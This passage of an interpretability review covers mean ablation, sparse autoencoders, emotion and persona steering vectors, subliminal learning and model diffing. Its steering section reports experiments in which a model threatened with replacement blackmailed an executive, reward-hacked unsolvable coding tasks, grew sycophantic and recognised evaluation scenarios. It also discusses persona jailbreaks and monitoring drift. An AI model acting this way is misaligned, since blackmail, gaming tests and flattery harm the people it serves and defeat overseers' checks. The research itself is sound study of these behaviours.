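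*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* predicts how the average vector for each vocabulary item changes from layer to layer. A small error in an extreme entry distorts the prediction for every other entry, because normalisation divides them all by the same length. In GPT-2, fixing 10 extreme entries out of 768 at their averages over the text raised the cosine between predicted and actual centred vectors in the last layer from 0.76 to 0.84. Fixing extreme entries also raised it from 0.70 to 0.82 in Gemma-2, but lowered it slightly in two Llama models.

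The reference set also limits what an ablation can show about a task. Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, gave Llama 3.2 1B sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". They replaced each block's output at the idiom with its mean over all the idiom sentences. Replacing the output of layer 1's attention block lowered the probability of figurative continuations, such as "old", by 0.30 and raised that of literal ones, such as "angry", by 0.16. After layer 4 the replacement had almost no effect, and Oh and colleagues concluded that the later blocks add no new information at the idiom. But the mean still contains whatever a block adds for every idiom. Their result shows that the later blocks add little of importance that is specific to one idiom. The test could not detect a useful signal common to all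 idioms.

When researchers insert an activation from a second prompt, they also miss the effect of whatever the two prompts share. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The model has to notice that "John" occurs twice. If the second prompt contains three different names, one of the heads that help detect the repetition ranks second in importance among all 144 heads. If the second prompt only swaps the two names, the repetition remains and this head drops out of the top 26.

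A head's measured importance also depends on the state of the other heads. One head copies the correct name to the output. Inserting its normal activation into a run on the altered prompt raised the score gap in favour of the correct name by 2.58, but replacing the same activation in a normal run lowered the gap by only 0.29. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the gap by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from replacing only the 26 heads known to perform the task.

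An average can reproduce everything a model's attention contributes. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* replaced the attention heads of three Pythia models with versions whose attention between any two vocabulary items was fixed at its average over a large body of text. Early in training, the replacement did not change the models' performance on real text. It began to hurt performance around the time the models learned to continue patterns from earlier in the same text. Measured against this average, every head in the early models would have looked dispensable, because the average already included everything useful the heads did.

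## Sparse autoencoders and the dominant direction

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) stores the average activation in a constant, so its features describe only how each activation differs from that average. In many models, most of that difference lies along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). Delisle and Tan find that PC1 distorts both the usual score for an SAE and the choice of which features to study.

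### What an SAE computes

A TopK SAE, the kind used in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths z, and then turns z into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

z = TopK(ReLU[W(x − μ − b) + c])

x̂ = μ + b + Dz.

Here μ is the mean of the training activations, b and c are learned biases, and W has one row per feature. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and TopK keeps only the largest strengths. Each column of D is one feature's direction and has length 1. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂.

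If a model had some property to the same degree at every token, that property would be part of the constant μ + b, and no feature would reveal it.

Centring doesn't remove the effect of massive activations either. The few tokens that have them shift the mean towards themselves, but after it is subtracted they still lie far from it in nearly the same direction. In Pythia-1.4B, the cosine between PC1 and the mean has an absolute value of 0.949.

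Researchers often change the data further before training. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) subtracts a learned bias from each activation, then subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by its length. The SAE rebuilds this normalised vector, so the SAE's features carry no information about the original length. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a collection of SAEs for every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models, excludes the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Qwen Scope, a similar collection, drops activations of extreme length. Some researchers also penalise features that fire on many tokens, because these are often hard to interpret.

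### A nearly perfect score that misses a third

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B. For most models they trained five SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data.

The usual score is based on the unexplained fraction U, which is the average squared error divided by the average squared distance from the mean. The error splits into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the total. If PC1 has a share w of the variance, then

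U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂,

where U₁ is the unexplained fraction along PC1 and U₂ is the unexplained fraction of everything else, which Delisle and Tan call content. The SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and

U₂ ≈ U/(1 − w).

The reported error therefore understates the content error by a factor of about 1/(1 − w), the *dominance factor*, where w is PC1's share of the variance. If PC1 has 97 per cent of the variance, the factor is about 33, so an SAE that misses 0.4 per cent of the total variance misses about 13 per cent of the variance outside PC1. The formula agrees with the measured ratios to within 0.2 per cent.

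| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside PC1 | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.74% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 30.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 891.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.29% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The Qwen SAEs explain 99.96 per cent of the variance but miss 33 per cent of the content. PC1 alone would have explained 99.89 per cent, so we can learn little from the score about the thousands of learned features. Total variance explained also ranks the models in the wrong order. The Gemma SAEs score far worse than the Qwen SAEs but miss less of the content.

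The ratio of content error to total error depends on whether the inputs are normalised. For an SAE that OpenAI trained on normalised GPT-2 activations, the ratio is 10.9 when measured on the original activations but 1.03 on the normalised ones. A published score can therefore be reasonable or badly misleading depending on a preprocessing step that readers may overlook.

The information an SAE misses can matter for safety. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe on the original activations was nearly perfect, even on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) absent from the probe's training data. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions did significantly worse on the new data, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

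### Why the most important features don't recur

Researchers often rank features by how much zero-ablating each one harms the model's predictions. Delisle and Tan checked whether the top 50 features in such a ranking also appeared in SAEs trained with other seeds. They counted a feature as recurring if the other SAE had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

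In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 features did not recur, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The top 50 recurred less often than average in seven of the ten models, all with PC1 shares of at least 93 per cent.

This happens because an SAE can build PC1 out of features in many ways. Suppose PC1 is the direction (1, 0, 0) and a centred activation is (100, 0, 0). One SAE might use a single feature along PC1 at strength 100. Another might use (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0), each at strength 100, so that the second entries cancel. A third might use (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87) in the same way. TopK limits only how many features are active, so the training objective doesn't favour any of the three. Each feature in the second SAE has a cosine of only 0.25 with each feature in the third, so none would count as recurring.

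Setting the first feature of the second SAE to zero changes the reconstruction to (50, −87, 0), which is 100 away from the original activation. Deleting both features also gives an error of 100, so each feature looks as important as the pair. But three quarters of the squared error from deleting one feature lies along the second entry, where the original activation was zero.

The same thing seems to happen in real SAEs. Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature that lies outside PC1, leaving the reconstruction of PC1 intact. On average, this did 88 to 100 per cent as much damage as removing the whole feature in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models. So a large ablation effect can come from disturbing a cancellation inside the SAE, and doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses the feature's direction.

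Delisle and Tan use the term *tiles* for the features that together form PC1. Each model's SAE has only 38 to 106 tiles, about 1 per cent of the features in use, and at most 2.6 per cent of the tiles recur across runs. Features that point almost exactly along PC1 are much rarer, but they recur in every run.

The type of ablation matters too. Wherever a feature fired, Delisle and Tan replaced its strength with another of its nonzero strengths instead of setting it to zero. In GPT-2, 83 per cent of the top 50 then recurred without any change to the SAE, compared with only 27.5 per cent in Pythia-1.4B.

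Penalising the total strength of the active features also helps, because the single aligned feature in the example needs a total of 100 and each pair needs 200. With a strong enough penalty, recurrence among GPT-2's top 50 rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent. But features partly aligned with PC1 still made up 73 per cent of that top 50, and their number in the whole SAE grew from about 65 to about 1,300. A ranking can therefore have high recurrence and still favour PC1.

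### Taking PC1 out and putting it back

Delisle and Tan's main remedy, which they call *bypass*, is the removal with restoration mentioned at the start. They project PC1 out of the centred activation before the SAE receives it, and add the removed part, p, back to the output:

x̂ = μ + b + Dz + p.

The model gets back the exact PC1 component of the original activation, including the signal that its attention sinks depend on.

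In the table, damage is the increase in the model's prediction loss (cross-entropy) when reconstructions replace the original activations.

| Model | Top 50 recurring, standard SAE | Top 50 recurring, bypass | Reduction in damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 73.0% | 8.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 92.0% | 10.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 94.5% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 99.5% | 43.8% |
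| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0% | 94.5% | 2.8% |

Across the seven affected models, recurrence rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. Content error fell by 33.9 per cent in Qwen, but by less than 5 per cent in the other models tested. Part of the gain probably comes from freeing up features. At tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features in standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen were at least slightly aligned with PC1.

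Bypass works because it restores the component it removes. Delisle and Tan also fixed the PC1 component at its average inside the running models, without an SAE. The last two columns show how much the prediction loss rose with the average over all tokens and with a separate average for each position in the text.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Share without the first token | Loss increase, one average | Loss increase, average for each position |
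|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.01 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 5.87 | 1.86 |

An increase of 5.87 means the typical probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of about 350. A researcher who deleted PC1 from Qwen as a nuisance would therefore break the model almost completely. But the same deletion is harmless for some analyses. Linear probes for sentiment, topic and emotion averaged 86.2 per cent accuracy on Qwen's full activations and 86.3 per cent without PC1.

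The table also shows when the simpler remedy of leaving out the first token is enough. In Llama, as in GPT-2, PC1 mostly distinguishes the first token from the others, and a value that depends only on position can replace the PC1 component without harm. In Qwen, other tokens have massive activations too, so leaving out the first one has little effect. Even in Llama, the remedy works only when the text starts with the special token that is normally placed there. Without that token, PC1 still accounts for 91 per cent of the variance after the first position is removed.

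Filtering out every activation of extreme length is more thorough, but the resulting SAE reconstructs the excluded tokens poorly. On ordinary GPT-2 tokens, SAEs trained on filtered data did as well as bypass. When their reconstructions replaced the activations at all tokens, the model's loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for a standard SAE. When using such an SAE inside a running model, it is better to keep the original activations at the tokens excluded from training.

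Bypass leaves PC1 unexplained, and the SAEs still miss 11 to 28 per cent of the content. Recurrence across the whole set of features hardly improves in most models, and in DINOv2, a vision model, it falls from 29 to 17 per cent. Bypass does not help at the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounts for only 11 per cent of the variance.

Bypass also doesn't always make the features easier to understand. Delisle and Tan had one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict where the feature fires. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the top features' average score rose from 0.55 to 0.73 in Pythia-1.4B but fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes built from 20 features were about as accurate with bypass as without it.

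### Features that fire on many tokens

A *dense* feature is one that fires on more than about a tenth of tokens. Researchers have often suspected that dense features are artefacts, because training limits how many features fire at each token but not how evenly the firing is spread across features. Two features that each fire on 10 per cent of tokens count the same as two that fire on 19 per cent and 1 per cent.

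Smith and colleagues therefore added a penalty that grows with the square of each feature's firing frequency. The squares add up to 0.02 in the first case and about 0.036 in the second, so the penalty favours the even split. It eliminated nearly all dense features and made reconstruction only slightly worse. Average interpretability, weighted by how often each feature fires, stayed about the same or improved. But they doubted whether dense features should be removed, since these might represent meaningful directions that nobody had yet interpreted. The penalty might also be "sweeping the problem under the rug" by splitting each dense feature into several rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret.

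In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense features come from the training method or from the model. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, found the subspace that its dense features span, and removed that subspace from the activations. A new SAE trained on what was left learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE still learned dense features. The result was the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 features.

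If the training method produced dense features regardless of the data, new ones should have appeared in the remaining directions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that dense features come from a particular part of the residual stream. It does not show that the model uses that part, or that each dense feature has its own meaning. A workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that the subspace recurs across seeds but the individual dense features do not. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* finds the same pattern among unstable features generally.

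Most of the densest features come in opposite pairs. A feature's strength can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to record a quantity that is sometimes above and sometimes below its usual value. If every token has that quantity, such as its position in the sentence, one feature or the other will be active on almost every token.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues then looked for the roles of dense features in the Gemma Scope SAEs. The evidence is stronger for some roles than for others.

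| Role | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Position in the sentence, paragraph or text | The activation along the feature's direction correlates with the distance from the relevant boundary |
| Keeping track of the current topic (*context binding*) | Steering along the direction changes what the model writes about |
| Regulating entropy, or how spread out the next-token probabilities are | Removing the direction changes the entropy |
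| First letter of the next token | The feature's direction raises or lowers the scores of tokens that begin with one letter |
| Distinguishing content words from words like "the" | Word class predicts fairly well where the feature fires |
| Rebuilding PC1 | An opposite pair has a cosine above 0.75 with PC1 |

The context-binding features show how a useful feature can look meaningless. In one text, a feature in layer 12 fired on facts about a casino, while its opposite fired on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two features separated healthcare from a press conference. The researchers steered the model towards one feature in a pair and asked a language model judge which feature's earlier phrases the new text resembled. For the pairs that steered best, the judge was undecided in 2 to 5 per cent of cases when the phrases came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 per cent when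 they came from other texts. Researchers usually interpret a feature by collecting examples from many texts, which would probably yield only a vague description of a context-binding feature.

An early workshop abstract, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, said that dense features align with the main directions of variance. The full study found this only partly true, because one pair of dense features reconstructs most of PC1 while the others have little to do with the top five components. Delisle and Tan likewise found exactly two features closely aligned with PC1 in their SAE for Gemma-2-2B. The dominance of PC1 is therefore not a reason to dismiss dense features in general.

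Sun, Stolfo and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features, and almost all of their interpretations come from one model. They suspect that some dense features are noisy mixtures of rarer ones.

### Which frequent features can be dropped

Firing frequency is a poor way to find the features that mislead importance rankings. Many tiles fire rarely, and in Llama-3.1-8B they fire almost exclusively at the first token. Dropping every feature that fires on more than a tenth of tokens would therefore keep these tiles and remove features that track position, topic and confidence.

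Alignment with PC1 is a better criterion. Delisle and Tan ranked only the features whose squared cosine with PC1 was below 0.01, leaving the SAE itself unchanged. This excluded less than 4 per cent of the features in any model, and 77.5 to 96 per cent of the new top 50 recurred. The new rankings were also more useful for changing behaviour in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B. Delisle and Tan edited five of the top 50 features to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" when the subject changed. With the original ranking, this never worked in either model. With the filtered ranking, it worked in 9 per cent of cases in GPT-2 and 32 per cent in Pythia-1.4B. In Gemma-2-2B, where PC1 is less dominant, the success rate was about 65 per cent with either ranking.

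This is a good reason to leave PC1-aligned features off a list of candidates for study, but not to delete them from the reconstruction, because the model depends on the component they rebuild.

The lack of a clear description isn't enough reason to drop other dense features. A researcher should first remove their whole subspace from the running model, since the individual features are partly arbitrary, and check the behaviour under study as well as the average loss. Removing a subspace that tracks the topic of a conversation might hardly change the average loss on encyclopaedia text but still affect whether the model detects that a request has turned harmful. If the behaviour persists after the removal on several kinds of text, the researcher can reasonably leave the features out of an explanation of that behaviour.

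## Emotion, trait and persona vectors after centring

Researchers train an SAE without specifying which concepts its features should represent. To find a vector for a concept they have already chosen, such as desperation or the model's default persona, they usually subtract one average activation from another. The average they subtract determines what they can learn from the resulting vector.

### How Anthropic made its emotion vectors

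In an April 2026 study, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, 12 on each of 100 topics. They averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. For most analyses they used a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

One can write the average activation for emotion e as

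mₑ = c + g + dₑ,

where c is what any story by this model contains, g is what emotional stories add whatever the emotion, and dₑ is specific to the emotion. Subtracting the mean over all 171 emotions removes both c and g. Removing c is useful, because every emotion had the same 100 topics, so the subtraction cancels the topics and the general style of the stories. But suppose Claude has a component that signals an emotionally charged situation, equally strong for every emotion. None of the 171 vectors would contain it.

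The next step, projecting out the components that explain 50 per cent of the variance in neutral text, doesn't restore g. Sofroniew and colleagues report that this projection smoothed out some fluctuations from token to token, and that their qualitative findings also held without it. Leaving out the projection is an example of one of the three checks, repeating an analysis with the removed part left in. However, the unprojected vectors still lack the mean across emotions, so this check supports the projection but doesn't test the centring.

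The centre also affects how to read the vectors' geometry. Their first principal component accounts for 26 per cent of the variance and correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The second accounts for 15 per cent and correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, or intensity. The vectors for joy and sadness have a negative cosine similarity. With 171 vectors, centring forces an average cosine of only about −0.006, which is too small to explain their clear opposition. But they are opposed relative to the average emotion on the list, and could both lie in the same general direction when measured from neutral text.

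### Steering with the centred vectors

Vectors that lack g can still have large effects on behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people, and converted its choices into Elo scores, as used in chess. They added an emotion vector, scaled to half the residual stream's average length, at the tokens describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how strongly each vector's activation had tracked the model's preferences without steering.

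Much weaker steering changed how often the model misbehaved. In one experiment, an AI email assistant learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. The final version recognised such scenarios as tests too often to be useful here. Another experiment measured *reward hacking*, which means passing a test in a way that defeats its purpose, on seven coding tasks that no legitimate solution could pass.

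| Vector | Blackmail, vector subtracted (−0.05) | Blackmail, vector added (+0.05) | Reward hacking, subtracted (−0.1) | Reward hacking, added (+0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 0% | 72% | about 5% | about 70% |
| Calm | 66% | 0% | about 65% | about 10% |

Adding the "calm" vector has a drawback, because it made the model more sycophantic, meaning readier to go along with users who were wrong. Adding "happy" or "loving" had the same effect. Subtracting these vectors made the model less sycophantic but harsher.

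In one coding transcript, the model cheated under "desperate" steering without visible signs of emotion, so someone who read only the text would have missed the cause. It therefore matters what the vectors leave out. Steering adds a vector to activations that still contain everything else the model computed, including g, so the experiments show that differences between emotions influence behaviour but don't test what the emotions have in common. Steering with the average over all the emotional stories minus the average over neutral stories on the same topics would test this directly.

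### Other centres in later studies

Anthropic did not publish its neutral transcripts, so *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) built its own set. The replication uses a base version of Google's Gemma, which lacks the later training that turns a model into an assistant. It keeps the unprojected vectors to check how much the neutral set matters.

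*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) also follows Anthropic's study, but its formula projects neutral-text components out of each emotion's average without subtracting the mean across emotions. Its vectors therefore keep whatever emotional stories share outside the projected directions, so their cosines aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) contrasts each of eight emotions with the average of the other seven. This gives the same directions as centring, because subtracting the mean of the other seven from mₑ gives exactly 8/7 of the result of subtracting the mean of all eight. With so few emotions, centring itself lowers the average cosine between them to about −0.14. The study also projects out neutral components, which according to the paper may discard information about sentiment.

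Centred vectors can still support claims about how emotions differ. For example, *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) describes the subspace built from its centred vectors as the shared differences among emotions.

### A shared direction in a speech model

Subtracting neutral examples keeps the part that emotions have in common, so researchers can test that part by removing it. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, October 2026) did this with Moshi, an open speech model that listens and speaks at the same time.

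For each of four emotions, Kuli made a steering vector by subtracting Moshi's average activation on neutral recordings from its average on 800 recordings of that emotion. Steering towards sadness worked well, but a classifier scored speech steered towards anger or surprise higher for happiness than for the intended emotion. Moshi's activations do distinguish anger, happiness and surprise. A probe at layer 24 identified the right one 67.8 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing.

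The vectors for these three emotions were nearly parallel to one shared direction, with cosines of 0.89 to 0.94 at layer 24, while the vector for sadness had an absolute cosine of only 0.245. The shared direction accounted for 61 to 64 per cent of the four vectors' total squared length.

That percentage alone is weak evidence that the emotions have anything in common, because subtracting the same neutral average gives all four vectors a common part. If the four emotion averages and the neutral average were all equally far from each other, every pair of vectors would have a cosine of 0.5, and one direction would carry 62.5 per cent. Each of the four vectors would also have the same cosine with that direction, about 0.79, so the contrast between sadness and the other three is more informative than the percentage.

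Kuli next kept only a fraction of each vector's component along the shared direction and rescaled all the vectors to the same length before steering. Each column gives the score for the emotion Kuli steered towards.

| Shared component kept | Anger | Happiness | Sadness | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.184 | 0.503 | 0.647 | 0.139 |
| Half | 0.288 | 0.510 | 0.644 | 0.044 |
| A quarter | 0.119 | 0.534 | 0.658 | 0.043 |
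| None | 0.016 | 0.205 | 0.701 | 0.031 |

With half of the shared component removed, speech steered towards anger scored higher for anger than for happiness, and a transcription program got 22.6 per cent of the words wrong instead of 32.2 per cent. With all of it removed, the anger score fell almost to 0.001, the score of unsteered speech. The results for sadness barely changed, as expected, because the sadness vector hardly contains the shared direction. The changes in anger therefore weren't a general effect of altering the vectors.

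Halving the shared component removes less than half of it, because the vector is then rescaled to its original length. For a vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 to the shared direction, the shared component falls only from 0.90 to 0.72, while the rest of the vector grows from 0.44 to 0.70. The best setting for anger therefore kept most of the shared part and strengthened the part specific to anger. When the shared part was removed entirely, the specific part grew to more than twice its original size but produced almost no anger.

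The shared part seems necessary for Moshi to sound angry. It may correspond to arousal, which is high in anger, happiness and surprise. But surprise got worse at every setting, so keeping half of the shared part does not work for every emotion. The evidence comes from one author, one model and one set of recordings, with a classifier in place of human listeners.

Removing the shared direction also changed the cosine between the anger and happiness vectors from 0.69 to −0.56. When three vectors have nearly equal components along their main shared direction, projecting it out leaves vectors that sum to nearly zero, so the cosines between them average about −0.5. The negative cosine therefore does not show that the model represents anger and happiness as opposites.

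Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, report similar reversals among vectors for three parts of an empathetic reply: acknowledging feelings, interpreting the person's situation and asking questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, projecting the other two vectors out of each one changed the cosine between acknowledging and interpreting from −0.29 to +0.29, and the cosine between interpreting and asking questions from −0.45 to +0.45. Projecting two vectors out of each other always reverses the sign of their cosine. With three vectors, the original cosines determine the new ones, so the reversals contain no new information about empathy.

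The steering results are better evidence that the parts of empathy interact. Adding the vector for asking questions increased questions but reduced acknowledgement and interpretation in all three models tested.

### What a steering vector has to contain

A steering vector can share a component with other examples of the wanted behaviour, or with ordinary text. In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (July 2026), Ye, Ran and colleagues removed both kinds of component and got opposite results. They steered three language models towards 20 targets, such as mentioning cats, replying with many emoji or refusing requests. A judge model counted a reply as successful if it showed the target and was readable.

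Researchers often make steering vectors from text that already displays the behaviour. Ye and colleagues took such vectors, averaged over prompts and answers, and removed the component they shared with *execution states*, the activations from just before the model produces or continues the behaviour. The success rate fell from 52.1 to 30.5 per cent in Gemma-2-9B, from 52.7 to 33.4 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.1 to 14.9 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, a loss of 8 to 22 percentage points. Vectors averaged over answers alone, which had worked less well to begin with, lost 3 to 7 points.

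Ye and colleagues also made vectors from the execution states and removed what these shared with ordinary text. Suppose a prompt asks for answers about dogs, gives some examples, and ends with a new question and the unfinished reply "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The activation at "my" reflects the model's preparation to write "dog", but also the question and the unfinished sentence. They therefore ran the model on only the question and the unfinished reply, and subtracted the activation this produced at "my".

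In Gemma, the activations with and without the instructions and examples had an average cosine of 0.77, so the subtraction removed a lot. Steering with the average of what remained succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time. Subtracting activations from contrasting examples gave 60.1 per cent, and subtracting nothing gave 28.8 per cent. The matched subtraction also worked best in the other two models. (All these rates are the best over many layers and strengths, so they would probably be lower in ordinary use.)

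The opposite results make sense because steering adds a vector to the model's existing activations. A model answering a question already represents the question and the unfinished sentence, so the vector doesn't need to supply them. But the model isn't yet preparing to write about dogs, so a vector that has lost this part adds little. The Moshi result fits this explanation if the shared direction does represent arousal, because neutral speech would lack arousal and the steering vector would have to supply it.

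### The Assistant Axis

Centring can also hide a model's default persona, the helpful assistant that users normally talk to. In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues located this persona among 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, they collected 1,200 responses using five prompts and 240 questions, discarded those that didn't express the role, and averaged the activations over the rest. They also had the model answer the same questions in its default persona and averaged those activations.

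Lu and colleagues subtracted the mean across roles and computed the principal components. The first component ran from characters such as the bard and the ghost to roles such as the evaluator and the consultant. The default persona lay 3 per cent of the range from the consultant end. On each of the next nine components, it was at least 27 per cent of the range from either end. They then defined the *Assistant Axis* as the default persona's average activation minus the mean of the role vectors.

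The choice of centre determines whether the default persona is visible. For example, suppose the average activation is (1, 2) for the pirate, (1, −2) for the ghost and (5, 0) for the default persona.

| What the researcher subtracts | Pirate | Ghost | Default persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean of the two roles, (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | (4, 0) |
| The default persona's average, (5, 0) | (−4, 2) | (−4, −2) | (0, 0) |

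In the first row, the roles differ only in their second entry, so a principal component analysis of the roles would show only that difference. Their distance from the default persona appears only if the researcher also places that persona in the centred space. In the second row, that distance is the −4 that both roles share, and centring the roles afterwards would remove it.

In the real models, PC1 pointed roughly towards the default persona, presumably because some of the roles, such as consultant, resemble it. Its cosine with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 in the middle layer. A list of fantastical characters might have produced a different PC1. Lu and colleagues recommend computing the axis directly for other models, since PC1 may not match it there. Even the direct difference cancels whatever the default persona shares with the average role, including any habits the model keeps while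 playing a character.

The axis seems fairly robust to the choice of roles. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) contrasts the assistant with only five roles from the far end of the axis, and gets a vector whose cosine with the published axis is 0.831. Vectors computed in languages with a lot of training text had an average cosine of 0.918 with the English one, and those in languages with little averaged 0.713, so an axis computed in English may be less reliable for monitoring in those languages. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar contrast only as a measuring scale, not as a unique direction for the assistant.

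Position along the axis is related to harmful behaviour. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns between the models and various users. Coding and writing tasks kept the models close to the default persona, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them towards the role-playing end. In another test, a model played a role for one turn and then received one of 440 harmful questions. The further the role had moved it from the default persona, the more often it answered harmfully, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the angel and demon roles lay about equally far from the default persona, and the demon gave more harmful answers, so the axis measures departure from that persona rather than harmfulness.

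To limit this drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum τ for the component of an activation h along the axis v:

h → h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0).

The formula raises the component to τ if it is below τ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. They set τ at the 25th percentile of the values in their role-playing data and applied the formula in 8 layers of Qwen and 16 layers of Llama. This reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering performance on four tests of ability.

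The method depends on the uncentred component. If a monitoring system first subtracted each conversation's average, a conversation that had been far from the default persona since its first turn would look normal.

### When centring isolates the trait

Fine-tuning can also produce directions like these, including some linked to misalignment, and in one such case centring is the right way to compare them. In *subliminal learning*, a student model acquires a trait from training data that appear unrelated to it. For example, a teacher model instructed to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on those numbers starts to name cats as its favourite animal. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that such training raised the share of "cat" answers in Qwen2.5-7B from 2.0 to 67.7 per cent.

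For each trait, Blank and colleagues computed a teacher vector, the average change in activations due to the instruction, and a student vector, the average change due to training. Each student's vector was similar to its teacher's. But all the vectors came from prompts about numbers, so they could have been similar for reasons unrelated to the trait. The researchers therefore subtracted the mean teacher vector across traits from each teacher vector, and the mean student vector from each student vector. Teacher and student vectors for the same trait still had a high cosine similarity, while the similarity between vectors for different traits was typically near zero.

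Centring alone could not have produced this pattern. It makes each teacher vector's dot products with all the student vectors sum to zero, but does not determine which are positive. If training on numbers had changed every student in the same way, the students would have been no more similar to their own teachers than to other teachers.

Blank and colleagues kept the shared component in the vectors when they tested what the vectors do. Removing the teacher vector from the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. In a trained student, undoing the change along the student vector removed more than half of the trait.

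Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, made a similar subtraction in a model that processes both text and images. For each trait, such as cats, they took the original model's average activation on pictures of it and subtracted the average on pictures of other concepts in the same category, such as other animals. This removes what pictures of animals have in common, so the direction points towards cats rather than animals in general. After training on numbers, 53 of the 56 student models represented unrelated images as closer to their own trait.

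They also averaged each student's change in activations over all text tokens and added this constant vector to every token in the original model. This moved the model's representations of unrelated images towards the trait more than twice as far as training had, partly because training had changed text tokens more than image tokens. When the altered model supplied the text representations for an image generator, the share of pictures showing cats rose by 7.2 percentage points. Subtracting the average over other concepts had helped isolate each trait's direction, but subtracting the average change across tokens would have removed much of what changed the pictures.

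## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. To find out what it changed, researchers can run the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and compare their activations, which is called *model diffing*. If fine-tuning adds nearly the same vector to every activation, that vector is the main finding, but centring each model's activations separately removes it.

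Suppose the original activations are h₁, …, hₙ with mean μ, and fine-tuning adds δ to each:

new mean = μ + δ

(hᵢ + δ) − (μ + δ) = hᵢ − μ.

If fine-tuning adds the same vector δ to every activation, subtracting each model's own mean from its activations removes δ, so the two models look identical. Subtracting the original model's mean from both sets would keep δ.

### How constant the change is

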